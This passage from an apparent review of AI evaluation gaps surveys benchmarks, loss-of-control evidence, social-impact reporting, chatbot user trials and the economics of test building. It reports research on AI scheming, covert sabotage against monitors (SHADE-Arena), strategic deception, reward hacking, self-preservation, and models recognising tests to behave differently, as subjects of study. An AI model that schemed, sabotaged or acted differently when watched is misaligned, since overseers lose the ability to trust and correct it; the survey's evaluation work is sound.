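These tests come from every kind of evaluator. The UK's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks related to self-replication. Researchers at Anthropic helped build SHADE-Arena, which tests both covert sabotage and how well a monitor detects it. METR, an independent evaluator, published results in November 2026 on longer tasks relevant to AI research. The second row is only half filled because RepliBench doesn't test self-improvement.

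Developers also run tests that outsiders can't see. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Those tests influenced release decisions in an area where Bench-2-CoP found 17 questions. Bench-2-CoP notes that companies use confidential evaluations, including some by METR and Apollo Research, but argues that these don't provide public accountability.

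That argument has some force, because outsiders can't check such tests or run them on a competitor's model. A regulator with access to the results may still be unable to compare them. Suppose a model completes a task on 20% of attempts. A developer that allows one attempt will report 20%, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report about 89%, if the attempts are independent. Vanschoren notes that developers' safety frameworks lack common standards, so differences like this are likely.

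Evaluators can still compare models when the questions are kept secret. AI Luminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, applies the same procedure to different models and mixes public and private prompts so that developers can't simply train on the test. For evaluations that need deeper access, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for secure arrangements that let third parties detect and counteract a model's awareness of being tested. Neither approach requires publishing dangerous material.

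### Forty benchmarks for agents

The agent-safety review covers benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. It counts a benchmark as primary for a risk only if testing that risk is an explicit aim. Some benchmarks have more than one such aim and are counted under each risk, which brings the total to 49.

| Risk | Primary benchmarks | Share peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | 22% |
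| Memory and stored state | 7 | 71% |
| Autonomy and control | 6 | 17% |
| Privacy | 6 | 67% |
| Hidden instructions in data | 5 | 60% |
| Misuse of tools by mistake | 5 | 60% |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 | 25% |
| Misaligned goals | 4 | 50% |
| Effects on the physical world and other systems | 3 | 33% |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 | – |

The first author assigned the codes. Three language models then checked them for errors and suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells. The researchers warn that this isn't independent coding, because the models saw the existing codes.

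The agent review reports zero for robustness while Bench-2-CoP found 36,258 questions about reliability because the two papers use different criteria. Bench-2-CoP can count an exam question as a test of reliability. The agent review looks for tests of whether an agent acts on invented facts, lets one error spread through a plan, or behaves safely under one wording but unsafely under another with the same meaning.

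The zero is also partly due to the review's inclusion rules, which leave out benchmarks that measure only how well agents do their tasks. A test like τ-bench, which checks whether an agent succeeds several times in a row, would not qualify. Such reliability tests usually treat all failures alike, so failing to send a receipt would count the same as deleting the customer database. Extending them to record the harm from each failure would fill much of the gap.

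Autonomy and control looks better covered, but all six benchmarks run in sandboxes, isolated environments where the agent can do no real damage. Five of the six measure only safety, so a model that refused every task could get an excellent score. Small differences in setup can also change results a lot, so a developer and an outside tester could easily reach opposite conclusions from nominally the same evaluation. In Scheming Propensity, one of the six, removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

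The researchers also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks to see whether they ranked the models similarly. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10. Unrelated rankings would show at least that much agreement 94% of the time. The benchmarks can rank models differently without being bad, since they test different things. For example, a model may be good at refusing to help criminals but bad at ignoring instructions hidden in an email. A good score on one benchmark is therefore little evidence that an agent is safe in general. None of the four is mainly about autonomy and control, so the check doesn't show whether tests in that row agree with each other.

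### Weak evidence in filled cells

Even where tests exist, their results may not support strong conclusions. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measures the intended property, whether it covers all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. An "insufficient" rating on any criterion made the evidence "speculative". Mostly cautionary ratings made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the study's result.

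Six properties were rated weakly plausible, a label that describes the strength of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments. Reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) had two studies that agreed with each other. The other four were agency, persuasion, self-preservation and goal misgeneralization, in which a model carries the wrong goal into new situations.

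Two studies of autonomous replication had opposite results, so the topic was rated speculative. An ordinary gap map would show only that two studies had covered it.

No study got a high rating for how well its findings would hold in real use. For the most dangerous properties this may never change, because a fully realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would involve letting it try. Uuk and colleagues therefore think that doing research responsibly may limit how good the evidence can get. Regulators who demand the same standard of proof for loss of control as for a risk like biased hiring might never get it.

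They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, "weakly implausible". The rating depended on the scoring, since a stricter reading made it "highly implausible" and a more generous one could have made it "weakly plausible". It also already looks out of date, because the studies covered systems only up to mid-2025. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

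This makes reassuring results in particular harder to trust. When a model behaves well in a test that it recognizes as a test, evaluators can't tell whether it would do so when it thinks nobody is checking. They still learn something from bad behavior in such a test, though perhaps not how the model would act elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They judged that the systems of early 2026 posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but much stronger models have come out since.

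### Risks that nobody has listed

All the maps so far start from a list of risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* instead sorts 210 safety benchmarks by how much people knew about the risk each one covers. Its grid combines awareness (whether safety testers have the risk in mind) with understanding (whether there is solid knowledge of how it occurs).

| Type of risk | Aware? | Understood? | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
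|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | Fixed prompts that tend to produce toxic text | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | An automated search for new weaknesses in a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | Performance on data unlike the training data, a problem long studied elsewhere in machine learning | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | Letting several agents interact and watching for surprises | 2 |

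The last row, for unknown risks, covers benchmarks whose method can reveal behavior that nobody had anticipated. The researchers classify these benchmarks by method because a risk is no longer unknown once a benchmark exists for it. Two benchmarks qualify. For one, Perez and colleagues had language models write large numbers of test questions and found, among other things, that some behaviors got worse as models grew. The other, LLMArena, puts several agents together and revealed herding, in which agents copy one another.

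However, the boundary is blurry. Perez and colleagues chose in advance many of the behaviors they tested, and were surprised by how the results changed with model size. That could just as well be a known unknown. The classification also changes over time. Researchers now routinely test for flattery of users, one of the behaviors that Perez and colleagues uncovered, so anyone repeating their tests today would be checking a known risk.

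The researchers describe their exact counts as indicative, which matters much more for the 2 than for the 170. The 210 papers aren't a random sample, but if they were, finding 2 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.4%. The team coded papers in batches until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, which seemed to happen after 160, and then coded 50 more to check. This works well for common patterns, but if a type of benchmark makes up 1% of the field, there is about a 60% chance that none of the extra 50 would belong to it.

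The search also required the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract. Papers on fixed tests of familiar risks usually use that word, but a team that discovers something odd while red-teaming a model may not. Known risks probably do dominate, but this search would have missed some of the exploratory work.

Two other counts from the review matter for catastrophic risks. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 (68%) rely on single-turn exchanges, which can't show a plan that unfolds over many steps. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those justify their scale with a source such as earlier research or an industry standard. In the other 174, an insult and usable instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure, so a model that became ruder but stopped helping with weapons might appear to have become less safe.

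## Coverage of effects on users and society

Suppose a chatbot correctly solves an algebra problem. A parent checking homework may find the solution useful. A pupil who copies one like it every evening for a year may never learn algebra, and if most pupils do the same, employers will eventually notice the lack of skill. The solution is the same in each case, but its effect depends on who uses the system, for how long and at what scale, so a test of the model's output alone can't measure that effect.

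Few evaluations look at effects on users and society, as the 5.3% share for systemic impact in Google DeepMind's first catalogue suggested. The largest recent review of the area is narrower, covering what developers and outsiders publish about a model's social impact.

### What developers and outsiders report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers the reports that accompanied 186 model releases, plus 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from developers, and 20 contained a developer's results for both its own and other companies' models. The search ended in October 2025, so the paper doesn't cover the past year's models.

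Sixteen volunteers scored the reports on seven dimensions, from 0 to 3. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand or repeat the test. For environmental and financial costs, naming the hardware was enough for a 1, because others can use it to estimate them. Two people independently scored 390 items. They agreed exactly on 85.4% and differed by more than one point on only 3.8%, so the scores are fairly reliable.

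| Dimension | Release reports with any mention (of 186) | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Financial costs | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Labor conditions of data workers and moderators | 15 (8.06%) | 0 |

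An entry is one model's score on one dimension from one source, so a paper that tests ten models for bias adds ten.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 for detail, while third-party reports averaged 2.64. The first-party average appears to include reports that developers published after release. The quarterly figures imply an average of only about 0.56 for the reports customers see when a model comes out.

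### Is the comparison fair?

The team found third-party papers by searching for each topic, with phrases like "evaluating foundation models on bias", and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper found for its work on bias did not get zeros for the six other topics, such as energy and labor. By contrast, the team scored every release report on all seven topics, whatever it covered, and 873 of the 1,302 scores were zero. The scoring therefore penalizes developers for topics they leave out but hardly penalizes third parties for doing the same.

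Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7, roughly one point below the third-party average instead of two. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the type of document, since a paper about a single test has to explain its method to pass peer review, while a release report may describe the same test in one line. The scores measure only detail. Reuel and colleagues did not assess whether the evaluations were sound, so a thorough description of a bad test could get a 3.

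The lack of reporting by developers is a more solid finding than the comparison. Two thirds of their release reports contain nothing on bias, and 92% contain nothing on labor conditions.

### The decline in reporting, and what interviewees say about it

Grouping the quarterly averages by year gives the following scores for release reports.

| Year of release | Models | Environment | Bias | Privacy | Labor |
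|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Environmental reporting fell the most. Reuel and colleagues say the significant decline began in the third quarter of 2023, but much of the drop in these averages came earlier. The mix of companies also changed, and the dataset has only 17 models from 2022, so comparisons within a company are better evidence than the averages. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the dataset.

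The decline for bias is less steady. In the third quarter of 2025 the average rose back to 1.09, the highest since early 2023, although that figure is based on 11 models.

The team also interviewed ten people in autumn 2025. Five worked at companies, two at nonprofits, two at universities and one at a civil society organization, so not all of them could speak for a developer. One company employee said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. Another said that the environment was a touchy subject and that companies report nothing about it to avoid looking bad. A university researcher thought that companies focus on toxic output because it can embarrass them, while bias threatens their reputation less.

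The first employee added that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others gave practical reasons, such as a lack of good tests or of staff to run them. These reasons may well explain the gaps for privacy and labor, but they explain the environmental gap poorly, since developers used to report more on that topic.

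According to the interview guide, interviewers showed people the charts before asking what caused the trends, so the answers are possible explanations of the decline and don't independently confirm it.

### What only the developer knows

Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias by sending it prompts, but to work out the energy used in training, they need to know which chips the developer used and for how long. The emissions also depend on where the data center is. If training took 10 million kilowatt-hours, it would emit 500 tonnes of CO₂ on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 6,000 tonnes on one that emits 600 grams. One interviewee complained that some providers of computing power won't even reveal a data center's zip code.

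If a model's weights are public, outsiders can at least run it and measure the electricity it uses on their own machines. Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, and the study found no environmental reporting in nine Anthropic releases and no outside estimates for its models.

Labor conditions are even harder to study from outside. Researchers can't learn by prompting a model who labelled its training data, in which country, for what pay, or how much violent material they had to look at. This helps explain the zero in the table. Another reason is that the search used only the keywords "moderation" and "labor", and a newspaper investigation of a contractor would not have qualified.

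Outsiders can partly test whether a model was trained on private documents. If the model repeats a private document word for word, that document was almost certainly in its training data. But a document they fail to extract may still be in the training data, and only the developer can check.

Disclosure also tends to come late, after many customers have already chosen a model. Fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after its release, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared roughly six to eighteen months after theirs.

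### Effects that build up over weeks

Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as dependence on chatbots, changed beliefs, learning, jobs and the concentration of power. Of these, researchers have studied dependence the most, usually by randomly assigning people to different kinds of chatbot use.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activations of a Llama model to make it warmer or colder. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 people talked to one only once. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People who talked to the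 warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. Their psychological and social health did not detectably improve. An evaluation with one session per person would have measured the initial appeal of the warm versions but not how their effects changed over the month.

Flattery may also affect users gradually. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Those who discussed personal problems with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. The group with the flattering chatbot did not spend less time with other people.

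*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Their preferences about whom to turn to for support shifted, except among those assigned to non-personal topics.

Other trials found less evidence of effects on users. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), three weeks with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness compared with playing word games. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 89 people who used chatbots for emotional conversations for five weeks became more attached, but their self-reported dependency did not measurably rise.

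*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, gave up AI assistants. Half stopped for 14 days and half for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and some participants described asking family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. General well-being and working time did not change significantly.

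The result is interesting because hardly anyone would think to test an email-writing tool for its effect on loneliness. But the effect is small and its margin of error is wide, roughly 0.01 to 0.19. About 14% of the 14-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the other group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second only $5.71. The researchers adjusted for this difference and got similar results, but adjustment cannot rule out unmeasured differences between the people who left and those who stayed.

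Some studies have followed users for about a year, but they are less able to establish cause. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who stayed heavily engaged had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. But the follow-up survey measured engagement, well-being and time with others at the same point, so people who were already seeing less of their friends may have turned to the chatbot as a result.

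### Learning: a trial and a decade of data

Learning is the area where different kinds of evidence are easiest to compare, because exams without AI provide an outcome that everyone understands.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Those who mostly had AI write for them submitted better essays that day, but the advantage was gone when they wrote unaided a week later.

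Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, came to a gloomier conclusion from 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things around on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems, and high-school students' time fell by 31.3%. The youngest pupils showed no detectable change.

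On separate placement tests taken under supervision, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students used to get 70% right, that would mean about 64% now. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without AI.

The time data are much stronger than the result on knowledge. The 25% figure comes from only 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from 2% to 44%. The data also don't show which students used AI. Four of the five researchers work at McGraw Hill, which makes ALEKS and has an interest in whether students do its exercises themselves.

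Both studies could be right. Contractor and Reyes fixed the available study time, so their trial measures how much students learn per hour with AI. At home, students can use AI to finish sooner, and the ALEKS data suggest that many do. A trial that holds time constant cannot measure that effect.

### Beliefs, jobs and power

Most evidence on whether AI changes people's beliefs covers short periods. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured beliefs right after people read an AI's answer. Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect of flattery on intellectual humility over three weeks. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of conversation shifted people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. None of these results shows whether a year of daily use changes people's beliefs about vaccines or an election.

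Measures of job exposure, such as the OECD's, estimate which occupations AI could affect, not what has happened to pay or employment. Other studies test whether workers keep their skills when they work without AI. Contractor and Reyes describe mixed results. A drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, and programmers who learned a new software library with AI did worse when tested without AI. Skills tests can't detect whether firms respond by hiring fewer juniors, so researchers would need hiring and payroll records.

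Of the effects on users and society, concentration of power has the least coverage. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, describe earlier work on people who use AI to seek power as largely theoretical. They tested 24 models, which refused 3.1% of requests in which the user wanted to gain power, 14.5% in which the user wanted somebody else to lose it, and 23.6% in which the user wanted to take it from somebody else. When the user wanted to take power from a whole society, the models refused 41.3% of requests and gave some help with the rest.

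PowerBench measures models' willingness to help with single-message requests, so it can't show whether the advice works or whether people who already have power benefit more from it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real chatbot conversations. Severe cases were rare, but users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for harm. The paper recommends following people across several sessions, because effects could compound. Evaluations that do this still seem to be missing for concentration of power and for long-term changes in beliefs about the world.

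### Benchmarks, trials and population data

| Instrument | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Comparing every new model on the same requests | Whether anything happens to the user |
| Controlled trial | Showing that AI caused a change | Slow effects, and effects on people outside the trial |
| Population data | Following large groups for years | Who used AI, and what else changed |

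The main advantage of benchmarks is speed. Martorell and colleagues collected 495,936 responses, and anyone with the requests can repeat the test when a new model comes out. Trials are slower. Contractor and Reyes used GPT-4o, which was out of date by the time their results appeared. Their finding about how students use AI may remain valid longer than the exact gain in test scores.

Trials also need many participants to detect small effects. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the size of the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues reported. Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces that number, but a trial with 100 people would usually miss the effect. An effect that size may still matter when more than a billion people use AI.

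A larger trial would not capture effects that reach both the treatment and control groups. If a university replaces essays with exams because so many students use AI, students in the control group have to sit the exams too. Population data include such changes, but researchers can't easily separate them from everything else that happened in the same years.

Staggered access can combine some of the advantages. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), two groups in a course on mathematical proof got an AI tutor at different times. The group that had access first scored higher on homework until the other group got the tutor too, but access did not improve exam results. A ministry could give half of 200 schools access a year before the rest and compare exam results, teaching hours and dropout for whole schools.

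## Why the gaps stay open

A ministry that runs a trial of AI tutors in its schools pays the full cost, while schools abroad, parents and AI companies can use the results for free. A ministry may accept that, but most people who build tests work for organizations that need something in return, such as publications, customers or a better product, so they tend to test whatever helps produce those.

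### Tests as public goods

Once a benchmark is public, one group's use of it takes nothing away from others, and its builder can't easily charge users. Esposito and Zhang (2026) present a simple model of this in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A builder invests an amount *I* in a test's quality, for instance by hiring experts to write hard questions. The test is worth *V* to society, but the builder captures only a share α of that value and pays the full cost *C*. Investment is best for society where *V*′ = *C*′, when the last dollar spent adds one dollar of value. The builder stops where α*V*′ = *C*′, and so invests less, because α is less than 1.

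Esposito and Zhang don't specify *V* and *C*, so take *V* = 2√*I* and *C* = *I*²/2 as an example. An extra unit of investment is then worth 1/√*I* and costs *I*, and the two are equal at *I* = 1. The builder sets α/√*I* equal to *I*, which gives

*I* = α^(2/3)

A builder who captures a quarter of the value (α = 0.25) therefore invests about 0.40. Society's net benefit falls from 1.5 to about 1.18.

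This explains why tests might be worse than they should be, but not why some subjects have hundreds of tests and others have none. If α were 0.25 for every capability, with equal value and cost, builders would underinvest in all of them equally. The model then predicts uneven coverage only if α differs between capabilities. For example, if a builder captures 80% of the value of a coding test but 5% of the value of a test for loneliness, it invests 0.86 in the first and 0.14 in the second.

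Even that doesn't produce an empty cell, because in this example the first bit of investment always pays. A fixed cost of 0.1 for starting a project changes this. Someone would still build the coding test, which would bring its builder 1.11 before the fixed cost. The loneliness test would bring in only 0.03, so nobody would build it, although society would gain 1.4 from a properly funded one. Whether α really varies like this is unknown, and Esposito and Zhang list it among the questions for future research.

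Their account of influence applies more directly to coverage. If scores affect sales or regulation, a company gains by steering a benchmark towards tasks it is good at, and it gains more as the stakes rise. It can do this without altering any scores, by influencing which capabilities the benchmark includes or when its builders retire an unflattering set of questions.

The evidence that hard questions are expensive comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data and tests for AI. Its data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. Most earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. That fits the idea that good question writers are scarce, but the tasks include training work as well as evaluation. The figure doesn't show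 what a hard benchmark question costs, or how the cost changes as models improve.

micro1 also stands to gain from the paper's conclusions. micro1's own page on the paper gives Esposito's position as chief economist at micro1, which the working paper doesn't mention. micro1 sells evaluations to AI developers, and the paper recommends public programs to recruit and pay elite evaluators, whom it suggests the market may underpay. In a companion paper, *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue that human data work is a lasting need rather than a stopgap until automation is complete. Ansari is micro1's chief executive. None of this affects the algebra, but somebody else should check the claim about scarcity with other data.

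### What academics get credit for, and what they can afford

Academics need publications and citations. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies of problems with benchmarks. They report that dataset work has low status in machine learning, where building models brings more credit. One study in the review found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. Reusing a dataset saves a lot of work but also carries over its gaps.

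Citations can then keep a weak test in use. Researchers often introduce a new benchmark together with a new model, and Eriksson and colleagues describe how the model's popularity can make the benchmark a standard, even if its builders never intended that. Tests that people need may also be missing. Another study in the review compared what clinicians wanted from AI with the available medical datasets and found no benchmarks for the tasks clinicians requested most urgently.

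The review is better at explaining how these problems arise than at showing how common they are. Eriksson and colleagues started with a well-known critique of benchmarks, followed its citations, and kept only papers whose main subject was problems with benchmarks, so benchmarks that work well had little chance of being included.

Cost also affects what academics test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a blog post from the EvalEval Coalition, compiles figures on what it costs to evaluate one AI system once.

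| Test | What the system has to do | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 scientific tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | Write the code to replicate 20 research papers | About $4,200 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicate the same 20 papers in full | About $9,500 |

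Some of these figures come from older models, but newer models can also be expensive to test. In November 2026, *WebArena-Pro* reported costs from $166 to about $800 for 300 web tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. Most university groups could afford that once, but repeated runs are harder to afford. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents on the same tests, spent about $40,000 on nine models and nine benchmarks with one run each. Eight runs each would cost about $320,000.

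High costs can leave gaps in the results even when a test exists. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports skipping Claude Opus 4.1 on a web benchmark because the run was expected to cost about $20,000. Cost can also change what a test measures. OpenAI built PaperBench Code-Dev because many groups couldn't afford the full version. It saves money by not running the code, so its scores don't show whether the replication works.

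By choosing questions carefully, researchers can cut the computing needed for short-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5. A group with a small budget therefore has good reason to keep writing short-answer questions, even though more of the gaps are in long tasks.

### Scores that sell a model

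AI developers can afford almost any of these tests, but they gain most from those that improve a product or make it look good. Eriksson and colleagues found that benchmarks play a large part in marketing and attracting investors, and that many industry benchmarks focus on tasks with a high potential economic reward. A company employee interviewed about social-impact reporting gave much the same explanation.

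OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta had a different advantage on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. It entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the one it released. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit".

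Developers can also publish good scores and leave out bad ones. *GardenBench* (2026) describes this as the usual practice, but two well-known scandals and a general suspicion don't show how much it distorts the overall picture.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether developers train for the benchmarks they publish or report only flattering scores. It estimated each model's general ability twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a score and once from the rest. Either practice should make models look better on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against widespread exaggeration, though the test was coarse because a single published score put a benchmark in the first group. It also compared only existing scores, so it couldn't detect subjects that developers avoid altogether.

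Some omissions have reasons other than marketing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers may leave out example questions about chemical and biological risks because the questions could reveal sensitive information.

### Companies that report gaps and sell tests

In February 2026, Snorkel AI's *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026) called the gap between building AI and measuring it "one of the most important problems in AI". The company offered $3 million in grants for open benchmarks. By October, according to its *Open Benchmarks Grants* (2026), it had raised the commitment to $30 million, and more than 25 benchmarks were funded or in development. Part of the support is work by the company's own network of experts.

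Snorkel AI sells expert data and an AI evaluation product, so it stands to gain if developers and businesses believe the gap exists. Mercor and micro1 also stand to gain, and Mercor employees co-wrote the study that found few prominent benchmarks covering organizational work.

A popular benchmark also creates demand for practice material. Snorkel reported in November that training an open model on 1,105 tasks from its GDPval+ series raised the model's score on OpenAI's GDPval from 31.9% to 40.7%. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises training tasks compatible with SWE-bench and promises "published gains on public benchmarks". In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks.

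This may be one reason α differs between capabilities. Training environments and benchmarks both need tasks and a way to check success, so a company that writes coding tasks can sell much the same work for both, while a month-long study of chatbots and loneliness has no obvious second buyer.

A company with a financial interest in a gap can still be right about it. Snorkel's list of missing tests includes images, audio and video, and Eriksson and colleagues, who have no tests to sell, also found that evaluations focus too much on text. The financial interest is more likely to affect which gaps get publicity. A company with a network of doctors and lawyers will notice gaps that those experts can fill by writing tasks, but it has much less reason to point out that developers have stopped publishing their electricity use.

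People outside business can also benefit from pointing out gaps. In its blog post on costs, EvalEval urges readers to deposit their results in its own database. An academic who introduces a benchmark has to persuade reviewers that the existing ones fall short.

Disclosing a conflict of interest tells readers why a result might be biased, but doesn't by itself let them check whether it is. In *IBIB* (2026), employees of Iterate.ai rank eleven AI systems, several of them from competitors, on a test whose questions the company keeps private. They state the conflict openly and admit that readers can't check a private test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many AI experts hold shares in AI developers, so independent testers may have conflicts too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers financial conflicts manageable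 through disclosure and recusal, and political or ideological ones harder to spot.

### Buyers, funders and regulators

A hospital that tests an AI system on its own discharge letters gets most of the benefit itself. Publishing the test would take extra work, raise privacy problems and mostly help other hospitals. Esposito and Zhang describe companies' investments in this kind of checking as private and fragmented, with each company solving the same problem again. The Iterate.ai test began as an internal check before release. Some cells that look empty on a public gap map may therefore have been filled many times by buyers who saw no reason to share their results.

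Funders could pay for what the market neglects, but they have their own priorities. In the first half of 2026, the charity Founders Pledge gave $763,000 to three AI evaluation projects, including $700,000 for tests of manipulation (*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*). Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, asked for tests of agents that are relevant to global catastrophic risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a fund of over $10 million, paid for by developers and philanthropists. A call from the fund that closed in January 2025 focused on areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity (*AI Safety Fund*). The venture capital firm a16z has given grants to the teams behind SWE-bench and ARC Prize, which test coding and reasoning (*Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*).

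These examples are far from a complete survey of funding, but they suggest that philanthropists favor work on catastrophic risks and investors favor capabilities with a market. Slow effects on learning or friendship fit neither group's priorities very well.

Regulators need tests that match their legal powers. The EU AI Office gained the power to enforce its rules on the most advanced models on 2 August 2026. Founders Pledge funded the manipulation tests because manipulation is one of the risks those rules cover. A US executive order of 2 June directs the government to test models for cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. Neither the EU rules nor the US order gives officials much reason to commission a study of data workers' pay.

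A regulator or academic who wants to test something neglected may still need the developer's cooperation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. Those risks are presumably greatest for the tests a developer least wants done.

### A simulated market for tests

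Each of these groups also reacts to the others. Developers try to raise their scores, funders support the companies that score well, and customers read the leaderboards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates these interactions over 40 monthly rounds, with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In the main version, language models make the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the funders, while the customers and the media follow fixed rules.

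Every simulated AI system has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each of 13 benchmarks rewards a different mix of them, and the companies have to work out the mix from their scores. Customers' satisfaction depends on the system's true abilities, weighted by what each group needs. The simulation can therefore measure the difference between a published score and the satisfaction of the customers whom the benchmark best represents, which is invisible in real life.

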